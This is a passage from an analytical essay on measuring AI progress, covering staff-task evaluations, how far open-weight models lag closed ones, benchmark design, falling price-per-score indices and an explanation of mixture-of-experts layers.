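The use of code as the text matters less, because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared losses and ECI scores for open-weight reasoning models and got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose over time at 52% of the open-weight frontier's rate, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. So roughly half of these models' progress came from something that loss doesn't measure. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies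 to the leading closed models, but OpenAI's years of flat loss suggest that their share was at times much higher.

### Epoch AI's own staff work

Loss and most time-horizon tasks have the advantage of automatic scoring. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a test that lacks this. They collected tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the models by the standards they apply to human work. The models had to find the relevant context and use the right tools themselves. The October round had 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

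*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie at the top of the ECI. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in systems meant to check and improve what they write.

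Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the standard on any task. These results give very different impressions of the same work because a report can meet most of the requirements and still be something a manager would send back. Progress below the standard shows up only in the average, so the number of tasks passed could stay at zero for some time while the models improve a lot.

With only 11 tasks, a 17-point gap equals about two tasks' marks, so it is decent evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at this organisation's work but weak evidence about office work in general. It does show that models with the same ECI score can differ in practice. The ECI draws on dozens of benchmarks, but most of them have answers that are easy to grade.

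### Is the gap growing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning is a reason to expect such a gap, because a computer can grade a model's code and mathematics during training but not its choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

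METR's November results are evidence of a gap. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, though the same models usually match or beat skilled people at METR's coding tasks.

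Whether the gap is growing is much less clear. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. This doesn't refute Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, because the gap can widen while models improve on both kinds of task. A count of zero useful evaluations can't show a trend, just as scores of zero for both GPT and GPT-2 on FrontierMath would hide any improvement between them.

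Older evidence suggests the gap was not growing. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. However, a computer scored all of those tasks, so even the messy ones were verifiable, and the data end in early 2025.

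Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in mathematics and programming, and Naam's comparison shows slow growth in OpenAI's internal horizon. Both findings fit the idea of a widening gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks, but neither study tracked the two kinds of task side by side. WeirdML was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, but a computer scores it too, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence on open-ended tasks.

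Epoch AI's staff tasks come closest to a direct test, and the two leading companies' results differ. Between October and November, OpenAI's Astra improved by 7.6 points on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, which is automatically scored, but its average on the staff tasks stayed at 65%. Over the same few weeks, the best Fable model rose from 65% to 82% on the staff tasks. If the two rounds were equally hard, performance on open-ended work can improve very quickly, at least at one company.

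## Public and private tests of how close rival models are

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 nearly tie on the ECI, but their averages on Epoch AI's staff work are 17 points apart. How close two rivals look depends a lot on the test, so it is hard to say whether the leading models have converged. They look almost identical in human votes. Benchmarks put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters.

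### Human votes

Stanford HAI's case for convergence comes from Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings much like Elo ratings. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads by d points should win this share of the votes:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The table applies the formula to the gaps that Stanford HAI reports.

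| Date | Comparison | Gap in points | Leader's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI over Google | 205 | 76% |
| May 2023 | Best closed over best open-weight | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Best closed over best open-weight | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | Best US over best Chinese | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | First company over fourth | 22 | 53% |
| March 2026 | Best US over best Chinese | 39 | 56% |
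| March 2026 | Best closed over best open-weight | 49 | 57% |

The top four models had been about 97 points apart in the previous year's edition, so the leading companies did converge. The other two gaps had widened again by March 2026. In February 2025, China's DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of OpenAI's o1, but a year later Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39. Stanford HAI says the US–China gap has "effectively closed", which is fair about its size, but the gap widened over that year. Stanford HAI also gives the gap as 2.7%, which means little because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would fit the votes equally well but reduce the percentage to 1.6%.

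Arena voters can only reward differences they notice. If both models answer an everyday question correctly, voters choose based on style, so two models can have similar Arena scores even if one is much better at a week of programming. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can swap model variants without a public record and that extra Arena-style data improves Arena results.

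The leading companies were close on the ECI too in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. That put Anthropic eight points ahead of Argon, a gap equal to about six months of progress at the ECI's recent pace.

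### How many months behind?

The gap between open-weight and closed models is easier to track, because it can be measured as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI up to that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag since that date averaged four months.

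The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI bootstrapped the index and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April and scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had taken the closed record past that score on 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule the lag on Kimi's release date was five months. If Kimi also beat GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) in 5% of the resamples, the lag would be measured from 5 February, when stronger models replaced GPT-5.2 Pro at the top, and would be about two and a half months.

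The strict figure is more consistent with Epoch AI's other result, an average gap of 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11). At 15 points a year, closing that gap takes a little over six months.

For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of 3.5 months, which it rounded to three, and a gap of 7 points. That estimate also counted near-ties as catching up, but it averaged over score levels instead of days. Its 90% interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind. The lag also varied widely during the period. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until o1-mini came out in September 2024.

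### Private tests, longer lags

Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models may be too short, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks supports this. Open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open-weight model passing it, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. For example, DeepSeek-R1 passed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed in September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around then and has grown since.

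The difference between public and private tests is probably real, but it may be only partly due to open-weight developers training harder for public tests or letting the questions leak into their training data. The public and private benchmarks also cover different things. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, where the lag was longest, are private. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Some leaks also favoured closed models, since OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material.

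Private tests don't always show a long lag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own tests of hacking ability, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag for open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cautions that open-weight models had yet to match the large jump that closed models made in April. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the long end of AISI's range and compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

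### The gap that quadrupled in four days

In September 2026, Mozilla said in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models had "caught up" on capability and price, citing, among other evidence, a gap of three points on the Intelligence Index and five on the ECI. The three-point gap remained on 23 October, when Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported an Intelligence Index score of 55 for Moonshot's new model, whose weights were due within two weeks, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index, which put most of its weight (60%) on private material for the first time. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped to 46.

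The models hadn't changed, so the extra nine points came from the tests. The results that Artificial Analysis published for individual tests make it harder to attribute those points to the private material. The last column multiplies each gap by the test's weight.

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the 12-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
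| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 points or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 67% or less | 67% | none |

Artificial Analysis describes FrontierCode and CritPt as private, but not Terminal-Bench-Science or HLE-Diamond, which together account for about 7 of the 12 points. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers may have had little time to tune for it, and a new test can work much like a private one for a while. But HLE-Diamond's questions come from an exam that has been in the index since early 2025. If familiarity with public questions had been raising Kimi's scores, it should have helped there.

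A clean test for contamination and tuning requires public and private questions of equal difficulty. Artificial Analysis could run one, because it published a subset of AA-Omniscience that it had matched to the private set in difficulty and subject. If future open-weight models scored six points higher on the public questions than on the private ones, and closed models scored the same on both, exposure to the public questions would be the likely cause of the gap. Models that finished training before the subset came out could serve as a control.

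Harder tests can also widen the gap between models without any contamination, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. Testers can check for this by comparing the odds of a correct answer instead of percentages. If difficulty alone explained the wider gap, Kimi's odds should be lower by about the same factor on every test.

Opus 5.5's advantage over Kimi varies between tests. On Terminal-Bench-Science, its odds of success are 2.8 times Kimi's. The same ratio on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would give Opus 5.5 about 85%, but it scored no higher than Kimi's 67%. Some of this variation could be luck, since each test has only about 70 tasks. But the different skills tested probably explain part of it, because both tests have models work on a command line and differ mainly in that Terminal-Bench-Science consists of scientific research. Private tests of equal difficulty in several subjects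 would show how much of the variation comes from skills.

The new version also separated closed models from one another. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 points on the old version, but on version 5 Astra has 57 and Argon has 50. A weakness peculiar to open-weight models therefore cannot explain all of the change in scores. The October result is good evidence that the three-point gap understated how far behind Kimi was, but rather weak evidence that Moonshot had trained on the tests.

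### The case against averaging

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open-weight Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, had doubted that the gap was narrow well before version 5. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that a single score hides error bars, faults in individual tests and any result dramatically worse than the rest. Public tests are also easier to overfit, and he thinks the leading US labs have a better sense of which abilities matter. His rule for presenting Olmo is "no averaging across our evaluation suite". He expected open-weight models to stay 6–9 months behind, except in coding, where they would keep close. In April he added, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, that treating the gap as a single distance obscures which capabilities the models have.

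In June, Dborin (2026) calculated in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that open-weight models' lag on the Intelligence Index would reach zero on 3 December if it kept shrinking at the same rate. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was flat at just under five months. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two on coding, but had fallen somewhat further behind on most other measures.

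These results can both be right, because the lag on an index that averages several tests can differ from the average lag across those tests. Suppose closed models gain 30 points a year on a coding test and 5 points a year on a science test, and open-weight models are level on coding and a year behind on science. The average lag is six months. On an index that weights the two tests equally, open-weight models trail by 2.5 points and closed models gain 17.5 points a year, so the lag is less than two months, because the index mostly reflects whichever test has the fastest-rising scores.

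There are good replies to Lambert. Small tests are noisy, and averaging is the easiest way to reduce that noise. Someone with 18 separate results can also quote only the flattering ones. Ho and colleagues found that a single ability predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, so the average isn't meaningless. Lambert admits that he sees no obvious way to improve the index. Publishing the individual scores beside the average, as Artificial Analysis does, answers much of his objection if people read those scores too.

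### New benchmarks for each era

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to using one set of tests across many years. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark suits a particular period, because its makers design it to distinguish between the models of that time. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic work. For each era they chose a set of benchmarks, set the best result to 100 and averaged the scaled scores. They say that a closed lab opens each era with a leap, and the others then work out how it was done.

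By their count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the agentic era. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

The trend covers only three eras, and its last point depends on which model is chosen to mark the start of the era. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the firm's own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. Cloutier and colleagues start from Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use, which suggests that their benchmarks did not measure some of what defined the era. Matching an era's first model is also easier than reaching the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

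Statistical scales that link old tests to new ones are another way to address the original complaint. On Epoch AI's scale, the lag did not halve. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of their scores. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

### The lag in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag on the Progress Index on 3 December, the day Dborin's line reached zero. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

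The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure grew by one each day until 3 December. It will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Measuring the lag at release avoids this problem. Raschka lists release lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, which show no clear trend.

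Kimi is Chinese, so its 93-day lag is also an upper limit on China's lag behind the United States on this measure, since a stronger Chinese model with private weights could only shorten it. The limit covers only released models, and labs may have reached today's scores internally long before the public dates. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it.

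A three-month lag also represents a larger gap in capability when the frontier moves quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, a model that is 93 days behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. If it were nine months behind, the middle of the range on private benchmarks, the leader could handle tasks nearly six times as long. Open-weight models could therefore stay the same number of months behind the leader while the difference in the length of tasks they can handle kept growing.

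## Price data on what a given score costs

Cheap models now reach scores that only expensive ones could reach a year or two ago. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about 0.04 cents a question. Figures like these are probably the best support for the idea that AI companies now compete on efficiency. But estimates of how fast the price of AI is falling range from 7% to more than 90% a year, mostly because researchers define that price differently.

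### Three prices

The price per token is the easiest measure to look up, because companies publish it. It doesn't reflect how capable the model is, so economists adjust it for quality by comparing token prices at a fixed level of measured capability. Unlike either of these prices, cost per task also depends on how many tokens a model needs to do a job.

In this invented example, buyers normally pay twice as much per token for every ten points of ability.

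| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 140 | 150 |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $10 |
| Price adjusted to an ability of 140 | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens used per task | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.20 | $0.60 |

The price per token has stayed the same, the quality-adjusted price has halved and the cost per task has tripled. Even the tripling may mislead, because it counts failed attempts as well as successes. If the older model succeeds at 25% of the tasks and the newer one at 90%, each success costs $0.80 and $0.67 respectively, excluding the cost of checking which attempts failed.

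Real models with the same token prices can also differ in cost per task. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same score on the Intelligence Index and the same prices for input and output tokens, but an average task costs $0.14 with Muse Ember and $0.41 with Haiku. Muse Ember writes about a third as many tokens, and Meta charges 60% less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier request. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing between models automatically, Qwen-3.5-9B even costs 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano despite having a lower list price.

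Cached input affects cost because a model working as an agent rereads the history of its work at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for a set of coding tasks at the prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. Cost also depends on how a model works. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares eight models on coding and reports that some cost more than others on the same task. About half the file actions of costlier models such as Claude Sonnet 4 repeated an action on the same file.

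### The cheapest route to a fixed score

One way to measure the trend is to track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Epoch AI did this with per-token prices and found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the cost of running a whole benchmark, so models that need more tokens count as more expensive.

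They took prices from old copies of Artificial Analysis' pages in the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and used the cheapest provider of each model. Epoch AI's data supplied scores and token counts on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a set of competition mathematics problems called OTIS Mock AIME. Multiplying tokens by prices gave the cost of each run. They then fitted

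ln(cost) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c × t,

where s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. The middle term holds performance constant, so c is the yearly change in log cost for the same score. If c is −1.67, for example, the cost shrinks by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, every year. The main analysis keeps only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, on the grounds that a careful buyer would ignore the rest.

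| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues put the overall fall in the cost of a given score at a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Their coding result rests on 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility that the cost didn't fall at all. High scores on GPQA Diamond got cheaper much faster than low ones, with the cost falling by a factor of 31 a year in the top band of scores and only 1.7 in the bottom band.

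To find out why, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The cost of a given score from open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 a year on the mathematics problems. Dividing by 1.43 to allow for cheaper hardware leaves a factor of about 3, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. They attribute the difference between closed and open-weight models to shrinking profit margins.

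The factors multiply, so their shares are calculated from logarithms. Algorithms account for about 70% of the overall fall on GPQA Diamond, hardware for 21% and competition for 9%. On the mathematics problems, the shares are 48%, 15% and 37%. Algorithms have the largest share in both cases, but that share is what remains after estimating the other two, so it includes anything those estimates miss. A different hardware figure would change the result little. Epoch AI has since estimated that a dollar buys about 49% more AI chip performance each year, which would still leave a factor of about 3 for algorithms. The result depends much more on which models are included. With all open-weight models included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year before any allowance for hardware, which is statistically indistinguishable from no fall.

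A newer Epoch AI study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price of a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye add that the price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and that the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

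### Prices across the whole market

The lowest price available for a given score may change quite differently from prices in general. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and used item response theory to estimate ability from 4,605 benchmark scores.

Zhu first calculated a matched-model index, which compares each model's price with its own price a month earlier. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks software prices in a similar way. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this index fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in natural logarithms).

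The main index instead comes from fitting

ln(price per token) = a + b × ability + month effect.

Here b is the extra amount that more capable models cost, and the month effects form a price index for a fixed level of ability. The index fell 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

The two indices differ so much because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and a matched-model index misses the improvement because the new model has no earlier price to compare. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from rising ability. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The quality-adjusted index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

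These figures replace those in the paper's first version, which reported that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 a year, or 52%. That version included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped sharply that month, but the median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, so Zhu concluded that the drop came from the change of source.

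Zhu also withdrew the first version's result on the price of a completed task. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same figure for every earlier month. Two of the three versions of the per-task index rise and one falls, but the margins of error are so wide that each could be rising or falling. So nobody has yet shown whether extra reasoning tokens have cancelled out the fall in token prices across the market as a whole.

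### Same ranking, different price index

Zhu's ability scale uses ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Six of them worked differently for models released in different years. This could be because later models had trained on the questions, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it lowered the estimated yearly fall in price. The estimate dropped from 0.89 to 0.38 in logs (59% to 32%) when Zhu treated the ability estimates as exact, and from 0.75 to 0.35 with a method that corrects for errors in them. With the method behind the headline figure, it dropped from 0.51 to 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance.

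A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose model A costs $1, model B costs $4, and the scale puts B one unit above A, so that each unit of ability multiplies the price by four. Model C is then released at $4 and scores one unit above B. At the earlier rate it would have cost $16, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 75%. Now suppose that removing the suspect benchmarks puts B two units above A, while C stays one unit above B and the order of the models is unchanged. Each unit now only doubles the price, so C would have cost $8, and the fall is 50%.

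In Zhu's data, the removal roughly halved the price of a unit of ability but barely changed how much ability had risen. The problem doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants to know which model is better, but it affects a price index, which depends on the size of the gaps between models. The ECI's estimates of the pace of progress are vulnerable to the same problem.

### Can 40% and 90% both be right?

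A fall of 5 to 10 times a year means that prices drop by 80–90%, about twice Zhu's 40%. Gundlach and colleagues kept the best deals, while Zhu gave every listing equal weight, however few people used it. A partial check with Zhu's data suggests that this difference doesn't fully explain the gap. The cheapest token from any model above the median ability of January 2025 fell in price by 37% a year, and the cheapest from any model above the 75th percentile by 57%, both short of 80%.

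Timing explains some more of the difference. Zhu's index fell about 59% a year during 2025 and then stopped falling, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025. A 59% annual fall is a factor of 2.4, which is at the bottom of their interval for GPQA Diamond.

They also held constant the score on one benchmark, while Zhu held constant an ability estimated from many. Developers can probably train a small, cheap model to do well on GPQA Diamond more easily than they can make it good at everything, so the price of a given score on one benchmark should fall faster. But newer models tend to use more tokens, which should have made the cost of a benchmark run seem to fall more slowly than token prices.

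For 56 models with usage records from 2025, a variant of Zhu's index fell by a factor of about 7 a year, or about 22 with more weight on heavily used models. The first rate is within the range of 5 to 10 that Gundlach and colleagues report, and the second is faster than Roodman's overall 13, though both index rates cover only one year and one marketplace. I don't expect better data to eliminate the remaining differences, because the rates apply to different customers. A customer who stays with the same model saves perhaps 7% a year, while one who keeps switching to the cheapest model with the same benchmark score may save 90%.

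### The cost–score frontier

Buyers usually care about cost and quality together. On a chart of the two, the cost–score frontier consists of the models that no other model matches or beats on both. At the launch of version 5 of the Intelligence Index in October, Artificial Analysis published these figures for the three leaders at maximum reasoning effort:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
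| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |

All three are on the frontier, because each higher score costs more. Going from Sol to Opus 5.5 adds three points and multiplies the cost by eight. Claude Fable 5.1 is off the frontier because it scored lower than Sol and cost $13.04 a task, the most of the ten highest-scoring models.

A single model's score and cost also vary widely with its effort setting. Opus 5.5 scored 35 for $0.98 a task at low effort and 58 for $10.04 at maximum. That 23-point range is slightly larger than the gap between Opus 5.5 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 when both run at maximum effort. Opus 5.5 is poor value at low effort, since Haiku scores 36 for $0.41. The effort setting also matters more in the latest tests than in the previous ones. The difference between Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings grew from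 10 points in version 4.3 to 20 in version 5.

Whether extra effort is worth paying for depends on how much room the task leaves for improvement. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning accounted for 94.7% of the cost in the median run of a reasoning model, and that higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, four of the five coding tasks had success rates at or near 100% almost regardless of effort. The exception among those four was a task that came with only the original bug report, where the success rate rose from 47% at low effort to 99% at high effort. Clearer instructions helped about as much, raising the average to over 99%.

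*APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested five models with budgets of $1, $5, $10 or $50 per accounting task. Larger budgets raised scores, especially for expensive models such as Claude Fable 5, for which $1 bought very few tokens. At the higher limits, models on average spent less than the full budget.

A developer can raise its best score by offering a more expensive effort setting, without improving the model. A chart of maximum scores also leaves out real progress when a new model gets last year's best score at low effort.

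### How the frontier moved in July and November

In July, the top score on the index did not change, but scores below it became much cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers new models from SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot. Claude Fable 5 stayed in first place with 60 points at $2.75 a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 for $1.04. Grok 4.5 scored 54 for $0.31, compared with $0.99 for about the same score from GPT-5.5. At 51 points, the price fell less, from $0.32 to $0.21.

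In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65, and Muse Ember cut the cost of a score of 36 by two-thirds. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes Muse Ember as designed for work that agents repeat all day, such as extracting data and small coding jobs. Its price advantage is largest over Meta's own models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a page of results for the company's models, lists Muse Spark 1.3 as scoring one point more than Muse Ember and costing $2.39 a task, 17 times as much. As recently as September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had rated a lower effort setting of Muse Spark 1.3 the cheapest way to score 59 or more on an older version of the index.

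Models with the same score on one benchmark aren't necessarily interchangeable. Muse Ember matches GPT-6 Astra at automating office workflows, but it correctly answers only 21% of the factual questions in AA-Omniscience and declines to answer most of the rest. Haiku answers 35% correctly. Customers can save money by using Muse Ember to move data between apps, but probably not when they need a model to recall facts. Studies that track the cost of a fixed score don't account for this difference.

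Costs from July and November also aren't comparable. When Artificial Analysis introduced cost per task in June, it divided the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. It now takes the average cost per task in each test and weights it by the test's share of the index, according to its trends page. If an index gives equal weight to 3,000 questions that cost one cent each and 70 research tasks that cost $20 each, the old method gives $0.47 a task and the new one gives $10. So the increase from $2.75 for July's leader to $10.04 for October's doesn't show that the best model became more expensive to use.

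### Cheaper scores and higher scores

The price of a given score can start falling only after some model has reached that score, so the decline measures how fast the rest of the market follows. The price would keep falling for some time even if the best models stopped improving. That seemed to be happening for a few weeks in July, but not in November, when a much cheaper model and a much better one both came out.

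Efficiency can also help raise the top score, because a lab can spend the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose 3 to 18 times a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

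Some of the improvement in top benchmark scores may come from spending more on each run. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, GPQA Diamond scores among the best-value models improved about half as fast, and the best score available on a small fixed budget had levelled off. On the mathematics and coding benchmarks, holding cost constant slowed progress by only 15–20%. It made no difference for the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, though that sample is too small to settle much. Spending can't keep rising severalfold every year, so if it accounts for most of the gains on some kinds of task, progress on those tasks will eventually depend on how quickly computation gets cheaper.

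## Experiments with mixture-of-experts and smaller models

The largest open-weight models have quadrupled in size since late 2024, whereas we might expect models to shrink if AI companies had given up on capability and turned to efficiency. Their mixture-of-experts (MoE) design lets them use only a few percent of their parameters for any one token. Small models have also improved a great deal, mostly through better training, but the best-known example looks much less impressive on a harder set of tests.

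### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds many of the model's parameters. In a dense model, every token uses the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with several smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token.

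Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, describe the usual procedure. The router first scores how well each expert suits the token. If x is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and rᵢ is a list of the same length that the router has learned for expert i, a common way to turn the scores into probabilities is

pᵢ = e^(x·rᵢ) / (e^(x·r₁) + … + e^(x·rₙ)).

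The layer then runs the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the rest. It adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's preferences:

output = g₁E₁(x) + … + g_kE_k(x),

where E₁ to E_k are the chosen experts and each weight g is the expert's probability divided by the total for the chosen ones. Suppose there are four experts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

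Left alone, routers tend to send most tokens to a few favourites, so the other experts learn almost nothing. Developers therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α × n × (f₁P₁ + … + fₙPₙ).

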